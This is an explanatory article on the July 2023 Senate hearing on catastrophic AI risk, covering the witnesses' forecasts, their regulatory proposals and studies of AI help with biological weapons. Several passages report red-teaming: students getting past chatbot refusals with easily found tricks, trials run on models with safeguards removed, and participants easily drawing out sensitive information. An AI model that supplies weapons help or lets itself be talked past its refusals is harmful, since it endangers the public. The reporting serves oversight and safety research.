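# The July 2023 Senate hearing on catastrophic AI risk and how to regulate it

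## The hearing, its witnesses and what led to it

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate held a hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and how Congress might regulate it. The three witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. All three said that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale, either because people would use it to attack others or because people would lose control of it. Each proposed a list of measures. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws".

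The subcommittee is the Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024; S. Hrg. 118–108), the hearing ran from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, the ranking member, who was the senior Republican on a panel that Democrats then controlled. The chair and Hawley asked questions, as did Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn. The record contains no remarks by the fifth member, Jon Ossoff.

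### What a hearing can do

According to the U.S. Senate's *Committees FAQ*, committees exist to consider legislation, hold hearings and investigate. A hearing produces testimony on the public record, which senators can cite when they draft or defend a bill. A witness's proposal becomes law only if a member of Congress puts it into a bill, both chambers pass the bill and, as a rule, the president signs it. Blumenthal had the three witnesses stand and take an oath before they spoke, so any who knowingly lied would have risked prosecution, though the oath could not ensure that their forecasts were right.

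The testimony comes in several forms that differ in weight and detail. A witness first submits a prepared statement, which can run to many pages. The oral remarks are usually a shortened version because many committees limit speaking time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains. Amodei's prepared statement, for example, has a full paragraph on why he builds a technology he considers dangerous. His oral remarks covered this in one sentence, in which he said he would not have founded his company unless he thought the benefits could outweigh the risks. The senators then asked questions in seven-minute rounds.

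Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and a committee may print the replies, as Palmer (2007) notes. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for this purpose and said he might have some questions himself. The printed volume lists the three prepared statements and a newspaper article that Hawley submitted, but no replies. There are also no replies on the committee's web page for the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), and none seem to have been published elsewhere. The same subcommittee did print replies from its AI hearing of 12 September 2023, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) volume for that day. Perhaps nobody sent questions after the July hearing, or the answers never reached the printer. The witnesses' evidence therefore consists of their prepared statements and their testimony at the hearing.

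### ChatGPT and how a language model is made

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The program uses a large language model to answer questions and write text in ordinary language. It brought AI to the attention of many people who had never thought about it, including legislators. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained to the senators in plain terms how developers make a large language model.

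A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is. A model trained on enough text will predict "birthday" after "happy" because "happy birthday" is common and "happy under" is rare. The simplest models just count pairs of words, and the text they generate barely resembles English. A model that uses the three preceding words generates fairly grammatical sentences that wander off the subject. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used about 3,000 preceding words, and its output was coherent over long arguments and whole computer programs.

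Counting no longer works at that scale, so developers use a neural network, in effect a circuit with adjustable values, 175 billion of them in Russell's example. During training, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to these values to improve the network's predictions as it processes several hundred billion words of text. Two further phases turn this text predictor into an assistant. First, paid workers write thousands of conversations in which one person asks questions and another answers as a polite machine would, and the model learns to follow a question with an answer. Then thousands of people rank possible answers for accuracy, manners and avoidance of improper topics, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Russell said that this last phase made harmful answers less frequent but did not eliminate them. Anthropic used a related method, constitutional AI, in which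 the model criticises its own answers against a set of written principles.

Programmers do not write the rules by which the model answers. Its makers can look up all 175 billion values and still be unable to say why it produced a given sentence, which is why Russell called such systems black boxes. This matters for regulation because an inspector cannot learn how a model works by reading its values and has to rely largely on watching what it does.

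*Model weights* are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The witnesses and senators called such models "open source". *Compute* means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and also the chips that supply it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023. *Alignment* means making an AI system act as its designers and users intend. Bengio told the subcommittee in writing that this problem was unsolved.

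### From May to July 2023

The subcommittee had held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the witnesses; Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces his testimony. Blumenthal opened that session by playing a convincing machine imitation of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), the July session was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. A few weeks before the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that Section 230 gives social media platforms.

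Two weeks after Altman's appearance, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Amodei, Bengio, Russell, Altman and the head of Google DeepMind among them, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The statement gives no mechanism, probability or date, so it is evidence of little more than that many well-informed people took the danger seriously. Because Amodei, Bengio and Russell had all signed it, the subcommittee heard from three signatories and from nobody who thought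 the danger remote.

Extinction is an *existential risk*, a term that also covers humanity permanently losing control of its future. Much of the July hearing concerned *catastrophic risk*, the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. The witnesses said such harm could come from *misuse*, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause it, or from *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

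On Friday 21 July, four days before the hearing, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight promises they made. Their own staff and outside experts would *red team* their systems, which means testing a system by trying to make it behave dangerously. The companies would share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights against theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They would also give priority to research on social harms such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

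The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), narrows these promises considerably. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised to "give significant attention" to the gravest dangers, including help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, when they designed their tests, but they named no result that would keep a model off the market.

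In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments real and concrete. Blumenthal praised the president for acting, then told the hearing that the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable". He credited the witnesses with the point, and Russell had complained in his prepared statement about the phrase on attention. Blumenthal was right that the commitments were unenforceable, since they were voluntary and carried no penalty. "Unspecific" was a fair description of the passage on dangerous capabilities but less so of the one on model weights, where the companies agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs required it. The White House did not really disagree with Blumenthal, since it called the commitments "only a first step" in its own text and said that new laws would be necessary.

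Later evidence mostly supports him. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories, by then a larger group, on their publicly visible conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. A low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a broken promise, but that is part of the problem, because nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

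### The three witnesses

Amodei had the most direct stake in the outcome. He had worked at OpenAI, where he was among the first researchers to document how steadily AI systems improve, and then co-founded Anthropic. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated public purpose. It had launched Claude 2, a competitor to ChatGPT, that month. On the morning of the hearing, Axios (2023) described him as head of a company "known for being slow and careful to deploy the technology". Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least a tenth. Amodei agreed that this was broadly right and added that Google controlled no board seats. The Washington Examiner noted in *Hawley presses Anthropic CEO over Google stake and influence* that Google was also Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider".

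The laws under discussion would have applied to Dario Amodei's own company, Anthropic. This counts partly in his favour, since he was asking for mandatory tests that could delay his own products, and he wrote that they might slow the whole field. But his rivals would have faced the same tests, and a company that already did a lot of testing would probably have had less to change. His other main request, to keep advanced chips away from hostile states, would have hampered foreign competitors while placing little burden on Anthropic.

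In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei asked why anyone should develop AI if its risks are so severe, and gave three answers. First, the benefits would be profound if the risks could be managed, and his examples included faster treatments for cancer and cheaper energy. Second, if the United States gave the technology up, it would hand the power to adversaries who do not share its values. Third, the best remedies for the dangers of powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety methods and anticipate dangers.

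The first two answers are arguments for the country to continue, and only the last is a case for Anthropic in particular. That case holds only if one more careful company at the frontier helps safety more than it speeds up the race, and Amodei gave the senators no evidence that it does.

Bengio founded and directs Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind systems like ChatGPT. He was therefore warning about technology he had helped develop. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said recent systems had surprised him and led him to bring forward his estimate of when AI might match human abilities. He sold no AI product, but he had milder interests. He co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI and recommended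 Canada's draft AI law as an example to follow. He also asked for very large public investment in safety research, from which institutes such as his could expect to benefit.

Russell had worked in AI for more than forty years and had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and for the previous decade he had mostly studied how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Of the three witnesses, he also had the most experience with regulation. He co-chaired expert groups at the OECD and the World Economic Forum, and he had advised the European Union on its AI Act. Like Bengio, he wanted more public money for safety research, and one of the lines of research he recommended came from his own book, *Human Compatible*.

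### What they asked for

Among the requests, *pre-deployment testing* means safety tests done before a model is released to customers or the public. A *recall* is an order to withdraw a released system until its provider has fixed a fault. A *termination obligation*, or kill switch, is a duty to build in a working way to shut down a system and its copies, and to use it when specified conditions occur. *Licensing* means that a company needs official permission to develop or offer certain AI systems.

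Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness to name one or two things Congress should do right away. The last column gives their replies.

| Witness | Main requests | Priority when Hawley asked |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Secure the supply of chips, chip-making equipment and trained models; require tests and audits before release; fund research on measuring AI risks | Testing and auditing, in place quickly |
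| Bengio | Licensing, independent audits and liability; international rules; more safety research; research on defences against rogue AI | Spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable |
| Russell | Licensing and registration; recall; a termination obligation; a new agency; an international coordinating body; a right to know when one is dealing with a machine; a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people | A regulatory agency, and removal from the market of systems that behave unacceptably |

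## How fast the witnesses said AI would improve

The witnesses wanted their measures adopted soon because they expected AI to improve faster than Congress usually legislates. Amodei gave a formula for the pace of improvement, Bengio gave a range of years, and Russell listed discoveries that researchers would have to make first.

### Amodei's formula

In his prepared statement, Amodei called the speed of progress the most important thing to understand about AI. He wrote that one can roughly measure the power or intelligence of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same result with less calculation. In this formula, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

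Amodei gave each quantity a growth rate. The number of chips was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years (a factor of 1.41 to 2 a year), and algorithms were becoming about 2 times more efficient each year. He did not print the product of these rates. The slowest rates give a factor of about 5.7 a year (2 × 1.41 × 2), and the fastest give 20 (5 × 2 × 2). Over two years that compounds to between 32 and 400 times, and over three years to between 181 and 8,000 times.

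By the third year, the top of the range is 44 times the bottom. Amodei called the progress predictable, and in one sense it was, since even his slowest rates imply enormous growth. But his range of rates is much less useful for predicting how far AI would have got by a given date.

### How the rates held up

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and chips, has since measured most of these quantities. In its breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, less than Amodei's lowest figure. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, equal to his lowest figure. Training time, which Amodei's formula leaves out, grew by a factor of 1.53 a year.

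Total training compute therefore grew well within the range he implied. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 5 times a year since 2020. In his prepared statement, Russell cited the investor Ian Hogarth's report that compute budgets for the largest projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012, which works out to a similar rate of about 5.3 times a year.

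Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because nobody can count algorithms. Researchers usually fix a level of performance and estimate how much less compute a model needs to reach it each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at about 3 times a year by tracking the cost of reaching a given score and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. By 2025 Amodei had raised his guess to about 4 times, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

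Later estimates were higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that the rate was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It measures how quickly developers can match an existing ability, which is probably easier than reaching a new one.

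| Yearly growth | Amodei, July 2023 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a training run | 2 to 5 times | 1.69 times (Epoch AI, since 2018) |
| Chip speed | 1.41 to 2 times | 1.41 times (Epoch AI, since 2018) |
| Length of a training run | Left out | 1.53 times (Epoch AI, since 2018) |
| Training compute as a whole | 2.8 to 10 times (implied) | 5 times (Epoch AI, since 2020) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 2 times | About 3 times (*The Price of Progress*); about 10 times (Ho) |

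Compute growth of 5 times a year and algorithmic growth of 3 times a year multiply to 15 times a year, well within Amodei's range. Using Ho's guess gives 50 times a year, far above that range. If Amodei was wrong about the inputs, he probably underestimated them.

Ho's article also gives a reason to distrust the multiplication itself. Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment he describes, the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms therefore comes from buying more chips, and it would shrink if the supply of chips stopped growing. Ho thinks better training data accounts for much of the rest, and Amodei's formula does not include data.

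Amodei also wrote that these trends were unlikely to slow down soon. They did not slow down over the next three years, though some limits are now close. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. The leading companies have also expanded faster than the world's stock of chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold a larger share of the chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, half the rate of frontier training compute.

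### From inputs to abilities

The product measures inputs, although Amodei presented it as a measure of intelligence. No test could confirm that a model made with 20 times the effective compute is 20 times as clever. To predict abilities from inputs, a forecaster needs a record of how performance has risen with compute. Predicting dangers from abilities takes another step, because a high score on a biology exam does not show how much a model would help a person in a laboratory. Amodei covered both steps with what he called a straightforward extrapolation, and he used it to predict that AI would be able to help with biological attacks in two to three years.

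Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. The score has risen in roughly a straight line even though the inputs multiply each year. The new method more than doubled the rate of improvement, and nobody could have predicted that from Amodei's three growth rates.

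Newer models do not always take more compute to train either. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. The formula also ignores the compute used to run a model after training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

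### Bengio's range and Russell's missing pieces

Bengio forecast when AI would reach human level, by which he meant matching or exceeding people on most cognitive tasks. He had once expected this to take between a few decades and a century, but his prepared statement put it at "a few years to a couple of decades". He worried most that it might arrive within five years, by July 2028, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need much longer to prepare.

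Bengio gave no probabilities for these dates. When Blumenthal asked him about defences against superhuman AI, he repeated the range and said it was wide because "research is impossible to predict", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

Bengio had changed his mind mostly because of scale. He wrote that the method behind ChatGPT was not revolutionary, but that more data and compute had made it far more capable. He thought researchers had largely worked out how to build intuitive intelligence but still lacked something to do with reasoning. His colleague Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Bengio suspected from his own work that a breakthrough on the missing parts could be close.

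He also did not expect progress to stop at the human level. Computers can share what they learn and copy themselves, and in a few months ChatGPT had absorbed more text than tens of thousands of people could read in their lifetimes.

Russell used a stricter standard, artificial general intelligence or AGI: machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. He thought it unlikely that more data and computing power would produce this by themselves, and he named three conceptual breakthroughs that were still missing:

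- a design that guarantees a consistent internal model of the world, where a language model may only be predicting text;
- a cumulative way of learning and making discoveries;
- a way for an AI system to plan and manage its own activity over long periods.

Russell's example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. Physicists built it on centuries of knowledge, and he did not have even the beginning of an idea how a language model could do something similar. He wrote that researchers already had core ideas in all three areas, largely from outside deep learning, but had not yet combined them. He gave no date for AGI because he thought it was very hard to predict when they would combine them.

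Amodei gave no date for human-level AI either. His estimate of two to three years was for misuse. Under questioning, he said the risks from truly autonomous models were further off than that but "might not be a whole lot more". Blumenthal merged the three positions when he told the witnesses that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away.

The witnesses disagreed most about what would drive progress. Amodei extrapolated from more chips and steadily better algorithms, Russell thought the decisive ideas had not yet been discovered, and Bengio's view fell between theirs. They therefore also disagreed about how far ahead anyone could forecast, since a company can plan its chip purchases but not its discoveries. Their dates conflict less than they seem to, because a model could become dangerous in the hands of a skilled criminal long before it could run a laboratory or pursue a plan of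 its own.

### Russell's limits in late 2026

Russell also listed things language models could not do in 2023, which makes his view easier to test than most. They had no memory beyond the text in their input. They could not deliberate before answering, because each input passed through a fixed number of layers, so they struggled with complex plans. They also failed at adding numbers with many digits, even though their training data contained millions of examples of addition and hundreds of full explanations.

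The limit on deliberation lasted until about fourteen months after the hearing. A reasoning model still has a fixed number of layers, but it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back, so it can do far more calculation on a hard question than on an easy one.

Planning has improved a great deal, at least in software. Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told another Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AI now writes almost all the code at the leading companies. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a weakness in this kind of forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which is that it is unclear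 what task length would amount to replacing a programmer altogether.

No prominent test in 2026 still seems to include addition, presumably because it no longer separates one model from another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 points on Epoch AI's mathematical index in September 2026. A model that writes programs can also have a computer do the sum.

Russell was right that scale alone would not be enough. Epoch AI found that, on some tests, reasoning models were as large an advance as the transformer. But the advance came quickly, and from companies building on the language models whose limits he had listed. He had allowed for this, warning the senators against complacency because many groups were already working on the weaknesses. It is harder to say whether anyone has produced the consistent world model or the cumulative learning he asked for, partly because he proposed no test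 for either.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, months earlier than in Bengio's five-year case.

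Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Amodei's formula assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate. If AI systems do more and more of the research, that rate will rise as the systems improve, and the formula will underestimate progress.

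The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot, however. Six weeks before the November update, Kokotajlo told the senators that he saw about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's figures implied.

It has also been wrong in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their well-known scenario of rapid progress, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their dates also support a slowdown in frontier development, which they already campaign for. The METR estimate is still serious evidence, but a forecast that can shift by more than a year in six weeks is a poor basis for setting a date in law.

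### Writing law for a forecast

Based on his growth rates, Amodei told Congress to "skate to where the puck is going" and write policy for the technology expected in two to three years. A bill can take a year or more to pass, and an agency then needs time to write rules and hire staff. At his rates, the inputs to AI would grow 32- to 400-fold in two years, so rules written for the chatbots of July 2023 would be out of date by the time anyone enforced them. Near the end of the hearing, he named 2025 or 2026 as the target for having restraints in place.

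The objection to legislating for a forecast is that legislators have to decide in advance what will be dangerous, and may choose wrongly. Suppose Congress had taken the formula literally in 2023 and regulated every model above a fixed amount of training compute. A limit that covered GPT-4.5 could have not applied to its successor, GPT-5. The limit would also have weakened every year as algorithms improved. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, a developer can reach the same ability after three years with 1/27 of the compute. At Ho's rate of 10 times a year, the developer would need only 1/1,000.

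A mistake in the other direction would also burden companies with rules against a danger that had not appeared. Russell conceded in writing that nobody knew how to draft a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk.

Asked about the qualifications of testers, Amodei said the rules should have "some living element" so that officials could replace a test that turned out to be inadequate. He compared the situation to the first years of flight, when engineers knew little about why aircraft crashed and regulators needed a system they could update with each new finding. Bengio likewise said that the government's definition of a dangerous system would have to keep changing. Under this approach, Congress would require testing and an agency would keep the list of dangerous abilities up to date.

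This is a better design than a fixed prediction, but it gives the agency a great deal of discretion and works only if the tests can detect the abilities that matter. Congress would also still have to decide how soon to begin. Russell thought that uncertainty was a reason to start early, and he gave an example from 1933. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard, who had read the remark in a newspaper, conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that preparing too early would only leave people with time to spare, while preparing too late could be fatal to the species. His argument is strongest for measures that would do little harm if the danger came late, such as research and testing, and weaker for a rule that would hold back useful products for years.

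## The warning that AI could help people make biological weapons

Amodei wanted Congress to act quickly mainly because he expected that within two to three years AI models would provide enough knowledge to help people make biological weapons. This was the most specific warning at the hearing, and the period he named, roughly July 2025 to July 2026, is now over.

### Three periods of risk

In his prepared statement, Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. Short-term risks, which were already present or soon would be, included privacy violations, copyright infringement, biased or false answers, and propaganda. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction. He thought the same skills could also change the balance of power between countries. Long-term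 risks would come from systems that act on their own in the world and that people might struggle to control, and at the extreme these risks included a threat to humanity as a whole. Some problems, such as the effect on jobs, didn't fit a single period.

He gave most of his attention to the medium-term risks, which he told the subcommittee presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. The short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress already had proposals for dealing with them. He considered the long-term risks at least potentially real, but too abstract and distant to make policy for directly. He suggested that the best way to prepare for them might be to deal with nearer dangers first.

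He also worried about misuse in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, but biology was the field his company had studied. Anthropic later said it had focused on biological weapons first because the consequences could be so serious. A pathogen that spreads from person to person can kill far more people than its maker could reach directly.

### Scarce knowledge as a defence

Amodei's argument had four steps:

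1. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks and that only specialists have. This scarcity is one of the things that protect the public.
2. The models of 2023 could already supply some of the missing knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably.
3. If models kept improving at the same pace, there was a substantial risk that they would supply all of it in two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.
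4. Many more people would then be able to carry out a large-scale attack.

In Amodei's extrapolation, a model's reliability matters as much as its knowledge, because a plan with many steps fails if any essential step is wrong. As an illustration, if a task has ten steps and a model gives correct advice on each one 80% of the time, all ten pieces of advice will be right only 11% of the time. If the model improves to 95% per step, the figure rises to 60%. Help that is nearly useless one year could therefore become valuable fairly quickly, which supports Amodei's urgency. But the date is hard to predict, because a small error in estimating the reliability of each step leads to a large error in the estimated chance that all the advice is right.

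It is less certain that this knowledge would lead to attacks. Scientists learn much of their laboratory skill by practice, and nobody has written all of it down, so someone who has every instruction may still be unable to follow them. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and time. Amodei allowed for other barriers when he called scarce expertise "one of the things" that keep people safe, but he did not say how much protection would remain without it.

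The biological forecast was also why he gave Hawley a target of 2025 or 2026, to which he added "maybe even some chance of 2024".

### What Anthropic disclosed and what it withheld

Amodei's evidence came from a study that Anthropic had run over the previous six months. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a short account that Anthropic published the day after the hearing, reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model. They used a private connection without the monitoring that ordinary users faced. The company also built scored tests that it could repeat on later models.

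The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate and detailed answers at their own level. It did so rarely in most of the areas they examined, but often in others. Larger models showed signs of being more capable, and Anthropic expected models with access to outside tools to do better still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work and enable some tasks that the attacker could not do with the internet alone. It said both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

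Anthropic did not publish the questions, the scores, the biological agents involved or the steps the model had helped with. Amodei offered any senator a more detailed private briefing, and said that all the officials and researchers the company had already briefed found the results disquieting. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since a list of the tasks a model can help with would be useful to an attacker. But nobody outside the briefings could check the extrapolation, and the senators had to rely largely on the word of the company's chief executive for the most alarming claim of the hearing.

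The company also described two partial remedies. Changes in training made the model better at telling harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and automatic filters made it harder to collect a chain of expert answers. Anthropic had added both to its public model by the time of the hearing.

### The classroom exercise at MIT

Russell and Bengio pointed to different evidence, from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The instructors wanted to know whether chatbots would help people without scientific training cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that three groups of three or four people each had an hour and one computer with access to GPT-4 and other chatbots. "Dual-use" means usable for good or for harm.

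Within an hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, referred the groups to published laboratory methods, and suggested where someone without the necessary skills might look for help. Some chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got past the refusals with tricks that were easy to find online, and the third group met no refusals. In his prepared statement, Russell quoted the results at length and argued that systems giving such guidance should not stay on the market. He also cited researchers who had used a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Unlike a chatbot, which anyone could question in plain English, the program was a specialised design tool.

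Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their exercise was qualitative, and that they kept no detailed records of the conversations and did not repeat the questions systematically. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and the chatbots failed to mention a serious obstacle to making one of the viruses. Soice and colleagues wrote that one of the four viruses would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but that people without scientific training could not make it. They thought the more accessible viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released deliberately, so they judged the risk of publishing to be tolerable. They still expected chatbots to make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified suitable ones.

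### The missing comparison with a search engine

Neither study showed that AI gave people anything they could not have found with a search engine. The MIT students could search the web on their own devices during the exercise, and no group attempted the same task without chatbots. Anthropic did claim that AI had an advantage over the internet, but it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments still to be done. The laboratory methods the chatbots pointed to were in published papers, which a search engine could also have found.

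Researchers call the gain from AI over ordinary internet use *uplift*. To measure it, they give similar people the same task, let some of them use AI, and compare the results.

The first sizeable trials came out in January 2024. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 36 people work in teams to plan a fictional biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference between their plans. The models often refused to answer, so the trial may have understated what a model without safeguards could do. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less in its trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

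Those results justified some scepticism about the previous summer's warnings, but only as they applied to the models then available. The results were also based on written plans and answers. In March 2025, Anthropic reported a similar result. Novices using its latest model did somewhat better than novices without one, but even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

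### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest test with real equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

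In the summer of 2025, each participant had up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, about as long as Anthropic's experts had spent in total two years earlier. The organisers gave them safety training and a list of goals but no instructions. The central tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence.

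Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Other measures mostly favoured the AI group. More of them succeeded at the cell-growing task (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a very large effect is unlikely for models of that generation, but a moderate one is quite possible.

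The transcripts suggest that the models did not help more because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials when participants had to assemble DNA, although their instructions for growing cells were usable. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

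The results from the internet-only group also provide evidence against one of the MIT paper's claims. Soice and colleagues had written that published protocols were so detailed that a novice would hardly need a chatbot to explain them, but 71 of the 76 novices in this group did not finish.

### Novices at a computer

The gain was much larger on written and computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions and exercises ("in silico" means done on a computer). Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

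Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Many participants evidently got less from the models than they could have, and the gain could grow as people learn to use them better. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

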